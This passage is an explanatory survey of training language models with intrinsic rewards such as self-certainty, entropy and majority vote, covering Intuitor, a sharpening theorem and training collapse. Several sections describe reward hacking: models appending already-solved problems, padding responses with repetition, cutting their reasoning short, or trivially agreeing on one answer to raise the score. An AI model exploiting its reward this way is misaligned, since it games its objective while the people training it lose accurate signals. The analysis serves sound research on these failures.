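If 2 of 10 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right response has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The update makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all ten have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A penalty, β times a KL divergence, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

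Someone has to supply the answers or write the tests, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. The alternative is to keep the training method and replace the reward r.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the t-th token of a response y, |y| the number of tokens in it, and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The main replacements are:

- self-certainty: (1/|y|) Σ KL(U‖pₜ)
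- negative entropy: −(1/|y|) Σ H(pₜ)
- majority vote: 1 if the final answer of y is the most common one among N sampled responses, otherwise 0

Rewards for low entropy and for self-certainty are both high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, but they can rank distributions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats and the self-certainty is 2.08. If it instead gives two tokens 0.499 each and the other two 0.001 each, the entropy rises to 0.71, which lowers the first reward. The self-certainty also rises, to 2.42, because it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives the unlikely tokens.

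A language model trained with negative entropy as its reward resembles the agent that avoids surprise, except that the model generates its own observations. It can produce predictable text instead of having to look for something predictable, such as a blank wall.

### Intuitor

Zhao, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, trained models with GRPO on self-certainty alone. They call the method Intuitor. The training set was 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with seven responses per problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, in per cent:

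| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The first two tests are mathematics, and the other two involve writing programs and predicting their output. On mathematics, Intuitor came within a few points of training on correct answers. It did much better than that method on code, which was not in its training data.

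The result on code is fragile, though. Intuitor achieved it with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. With β = 0.0001 the LiveCodeBench score was 9.0%, and with no penalty it was 8.1%, which is worse than before training. The advantage also disappeared in larger models. With 7 billion parameters, Intuitor scored 19.0% and training on correct answers scored 20.0%. With 14 billion, the scores were 30.0% and 29.6%.

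A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, but much of this gain must come from using abilities it already had. It can't have learned that much mathematics from problems without answers, and before training it often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The reward still contributed something, because the 3-billion-parameter model's performance fell badly when Zhao and colleagues trained it on random rewards of 0 or 1.

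### Does it help to let the scorer change?

The self-certainty of a response depends on which model computes it. Zhao and colleagues compared using a frozen copy of the model from before training as the scorer with using the current model to score its own responses. After about 100 updates with the frozen scorer, the model began to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. Such text is easy to predict confidently, so adding it raised the response's average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the current model as scorer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that using it prevents the model from exploiting the reward.

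That is a fair description of the one comparison, but the paper's appendix contains a counterexample. Under the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It already did this before training, and training made the behaviour worse, even though the current model did the scoring. Getting rid of it required a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more sampled responses.

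A scorer that changes also lets the model raise its self-certainty score by becoming more certain about everything. The score has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the probability of any token approaches zero. GRPO weakens this incentive because a rise shared by the whole group cancels out of the advantages. When Zhao and colleagues dropped GRPO and maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

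Later experiments found collapse with GRPO too. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, found that accuracy on programming problems peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. As with skill discriminators, training the reward alongside the policy changes which errors the policy can exploit but doesn't stop it from exploiting them.

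### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, whether or not those preferences are right.

The majority vote is the easiest case. Suppose the most common answer to a problem has probability p, and all responses that reach it earn 1. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy multiplies the probability of each of those responses by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything:

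p′ = p·e^(1/β)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e ≈ 2.72. If it starts at 0.40 and a second answer starts at 0.35, three rounds give:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The model becomes reliable if its most common answer is right, but if the second most common is right, its chance of giving the correct answer falls from 35% to 4%.

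These figures assume that each round reaches its optimum, but a real update moves only part of the way there. He and colleagues state a theorem that p still converges to 1, and that the gap between p and 1 shrinks by a factor approaching e^(−1/β) per round. The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that p rises at every step. These assumptions do not guarantee the result, because p could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at 0.7. The stated rate requires updates that reach, or nearly reach, the optimum of each round.

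The reference model also matters. The effect compounds because the calculation measures the KL divergence from the latest policy. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, p would stop at the first optimum, 0.64. A strong penalty can therefore limit the damage in principle. With β = 0.005 and a reward of 1, however, the multiplier is e²⁰⁰, so the penalty would have almost no effect.

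### Accuracy rises, then falls

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Early on, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of the same model trained on correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four settings, such as the number of responses per problem, across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

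The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it finds the right one 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 38%. If sharpening makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% and stays there. Accuracy can then fall only if the most common answers change, and the theorem assumes they don't. In training, though, an update on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. A model can also maximize a majority-vote reward while ignoring the problems, for example by answering 7 to everything, because its answers then always agree.

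Lu and colleagues show how a confidence reward can produce both the rise and the fall on a single problem. In their example, a model has three possible answers, whose self-certainties are 0, 1 and 2 apart from a term common to all of them. Only the middle answer is right. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(θ × self-certainty) and rescales, with θ growing over time:

| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Right | Confident and wrong |
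|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

The winning answer is the one that the model originally gave least often. A majority vote would have favoured the first answer, so the two kinds of reward can fail in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified and that the proof omits the KL penalty.

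He and colleagues also found that the form of the reward affects how a model fails. One of their rewards was the probability of the whole response, which is a product over tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write short responses. Rewards that average over tokens don't favor short responses, but they can favor long ones. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model adds 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 0.06. With two such rewards, negative entropy and average log-probability, the model filled its responses with repetition. Training with self-certainty or the majority vote degraded more slowly.

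In all these cases the reward is computed correctly, so the collapse happens because the behavior that maximizes the reward is the wrong behavior. Sampling more responses would estimate the model's most common answer more accurately, but it wouldn't make that answer correct.

Using average log-probability as the reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

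They describe the eventual collapse as inevitable, which goes further than their evidence. The long run used only one small model. For a different model, already trained on a larger model's reasoning, the rewards from its vote stayed above 80% accuracy throughout the reported run. Training on some of their smallest datasets also caused no collapse.

### Programs that get shorter

Jin and colleagues tested four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. At training step 10, its responses averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, they averaged between 731 and 1,049 tokens, depending on the reward, while those of a model trained on test results averaged about 5,300. The shorter responses contained less reasoning and more repetition.

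Accuracy followed the familiar pattern of rising and then declining. The model trained with the negative-entropy reward reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that training on test results had reached by step 100. Shortening responses may have helped at first, because the model had a limit of 8,192 tokens and a response cut off at that limit can't contain a finished program.

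The direction of the collapse is less clear than the main result suggests. For three of the four rewards, the appendix describes runs with the standard 16 responses per problem in which response length grew to 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit. With 8 or 12 responses per problem, the same rewards produced short responses. These accounts conflict, although the evidence for shortening under self-certainty is consistent throughout. A response can evidently become easy to predict either by omitting the difficult reasoning or by surrounding it with padding.

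Confidence also became less informative about correctness. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model was more confident in both its correct and its incorrect programs, and the gap between the two was smaller than in the model trained on test results. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where confidence separated correct from incorrect responses better after training with Intuitor than after training on correct answers. A plausible reason is that their model had not yet collapsed.

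Sampling more randomly did not prevent the decline. When Jin and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, self-certainty training reached a slightly higher peak accuracy of 15.8%. Accuracy then fell to 11.0%, with responses under 600 tokens. A KL penalty slowed the collapse but did not stop it.

### Selective feedback

Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy. An average can hide a lot, because a response with many very confident tokens can outscore a better one even if the model was unsure at the decisive step. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, compares responses at several levels of confidence:

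1. Sort the tokens of each response by self-certainty, from highest to lowest.
2. Take ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly from the top of this ranking to the bottom, and average each.
3. Count one response as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.

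Training ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every reward is the same. The length rule prevents the model from doing what the programming models did, at least below that threshold.

The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on 12 mathematics and science tests. Every row except the first and fourth uses the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
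|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Selective feedback, at the end | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Selective feedback, best | 26.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Selective feedback beat Intuitor on all three models, even without choosing the best stopping point. On two of them it also beat training on correct answers, which is odd for a reward that contains no information about correctness. The correct-answer baseline may have been poorly tuned. The length rule could also explain the result, but in a separate test, adding a 550-token minimum to Intuitor raised its final accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.2%, while selective feedback reached 72.7%.

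The method seems to delay the decline more than prevent it. The share of correct responses in training batches still fell from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end, compared with a fall from 68.6% to 24.6% for Intuitor. The selection also does little to pick out correct answers. At the end of training, 73.3% of the responses it kept were correct, only slightly more than the 71.1% in the batches. A wrong response that is confident at every level can still win all ten windows. Lu and colleagues tested only small models and give no guarantee of stability.

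### Where these rewards still help

Intrinsic rewards have worked best on small sets of problems. He et al. trained on sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Training with a majority-vote reward never collapsed on 32 or 128 problems, but always collapsed on 512 or more. It was also stable on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, where the model trained, without the answers, on the same questions used to score it. This method, called test-time training, suits users who want the best answers a model can give to a fixed set of questions.

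In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments, test-time training only delayed the shortening of responses until about step 70, and accuracy fell from 16% to 10% when self-certainty was the reward. Either 279 problems were too many or the rewards were less suitable for programming.

It isn't clear why small sets are safe. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. It became confidently wrong on all of them, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved. In a similar test, training on single problems that the model mostly answered wrongly corrected its answers to two others. Those two were unusually favourable choices, because training on them directly had already changed the model's answers from wrong to right.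 Still, the improvement can't have come from learning right answers. A general push towards confident, well-formed responses seems more likely.

Intrinsic rewards can also serve as a warm-up before training on correct answers or test results. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass on self-certainty and then one on correct answers, and it scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on correct answers. Giving both rewards equal weight throughout did not help, and the model scored 63.2%. In programming, Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to test results at step 50, when the model scored about 15.2%. Forty steps later it scored 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on test results from the start. When they switched at step 105, after the collapse, the model reached only 12.0%. The loss from switching late was smaller with the other three rewards.

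The designer therefore has to know when to stop training, but can't tell from the reward, because it keeps rising. In practice, even a method meant to work without known answers needs at least a small set of problems that have them, so that the designer can test the model during training.

He et al. also measure how soon the collapse happens. They train a model on the majority vote and record the step at which the accuracy of its rewards drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point also gained more from training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. It requires correct answers, although they say it doesn't, because they define the accuracy of a reward by comparing it with the reward that the correct answer would have earned.

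### Paying for uncertainty

A curiosity bonus for a language model has the opposite sign. The designer might keep the reward for a correct answer and add λ times the average surprise of the response,

−(1/|y|) Σ log pₜ(yₜ).

Between two correct solutions, the model then earns more for the less usual one, which counteracts sharpening. The risk is the noisy television problem. A model that draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 has an average surprise of 11.9 nats per token. With λ = 0.1, this nonsense receives a reward of 1.19, more than the 1.05 for a correct answer with an average surprise of 0.5. The correct answer receives the higher reward if λ is below about 0.088. Giving the bonus only for correct answers also removes the incentive to write pure nonsense, but the model could still solve the problem and then add random words to increase the bonus.

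Uncertainty alone is also a poor sign of good reasoning. In comparisons by He and colleagues, models that had not been fine-tuned on example responses started with higher entropy than models that had, and they collapsed sooner.

Other methods reward uncertainty when choosing questions. In R-Zero, one of the systems that He and colleagues survey, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and it is penalized for repeating problems. Without further checks, it could score well by asking for the results of coin tosses, because the solver's confidence would stay at 50% however much it learned. The solver is rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers. This conflicts with the proposer's reward, which favors questions that split the solver's answers, because the most common answer to those questions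 is least likely to be right.

Rewards for learning don't favor unpredictable problems, such as guessing coin tosses, because practice doesn't improve performance on them. In CPMobius, one model sets problems for another and is rewarded for changes in the other model's performance, which is a form of learning progress. RLP has a model reason before it predicts the next token of an existing document, and rewards it for how much the reasoning improves the prediction. The model can't raise this reward just by becoming more confident, because someone else wrote the document and a confident wrong prediction lowers the reward.
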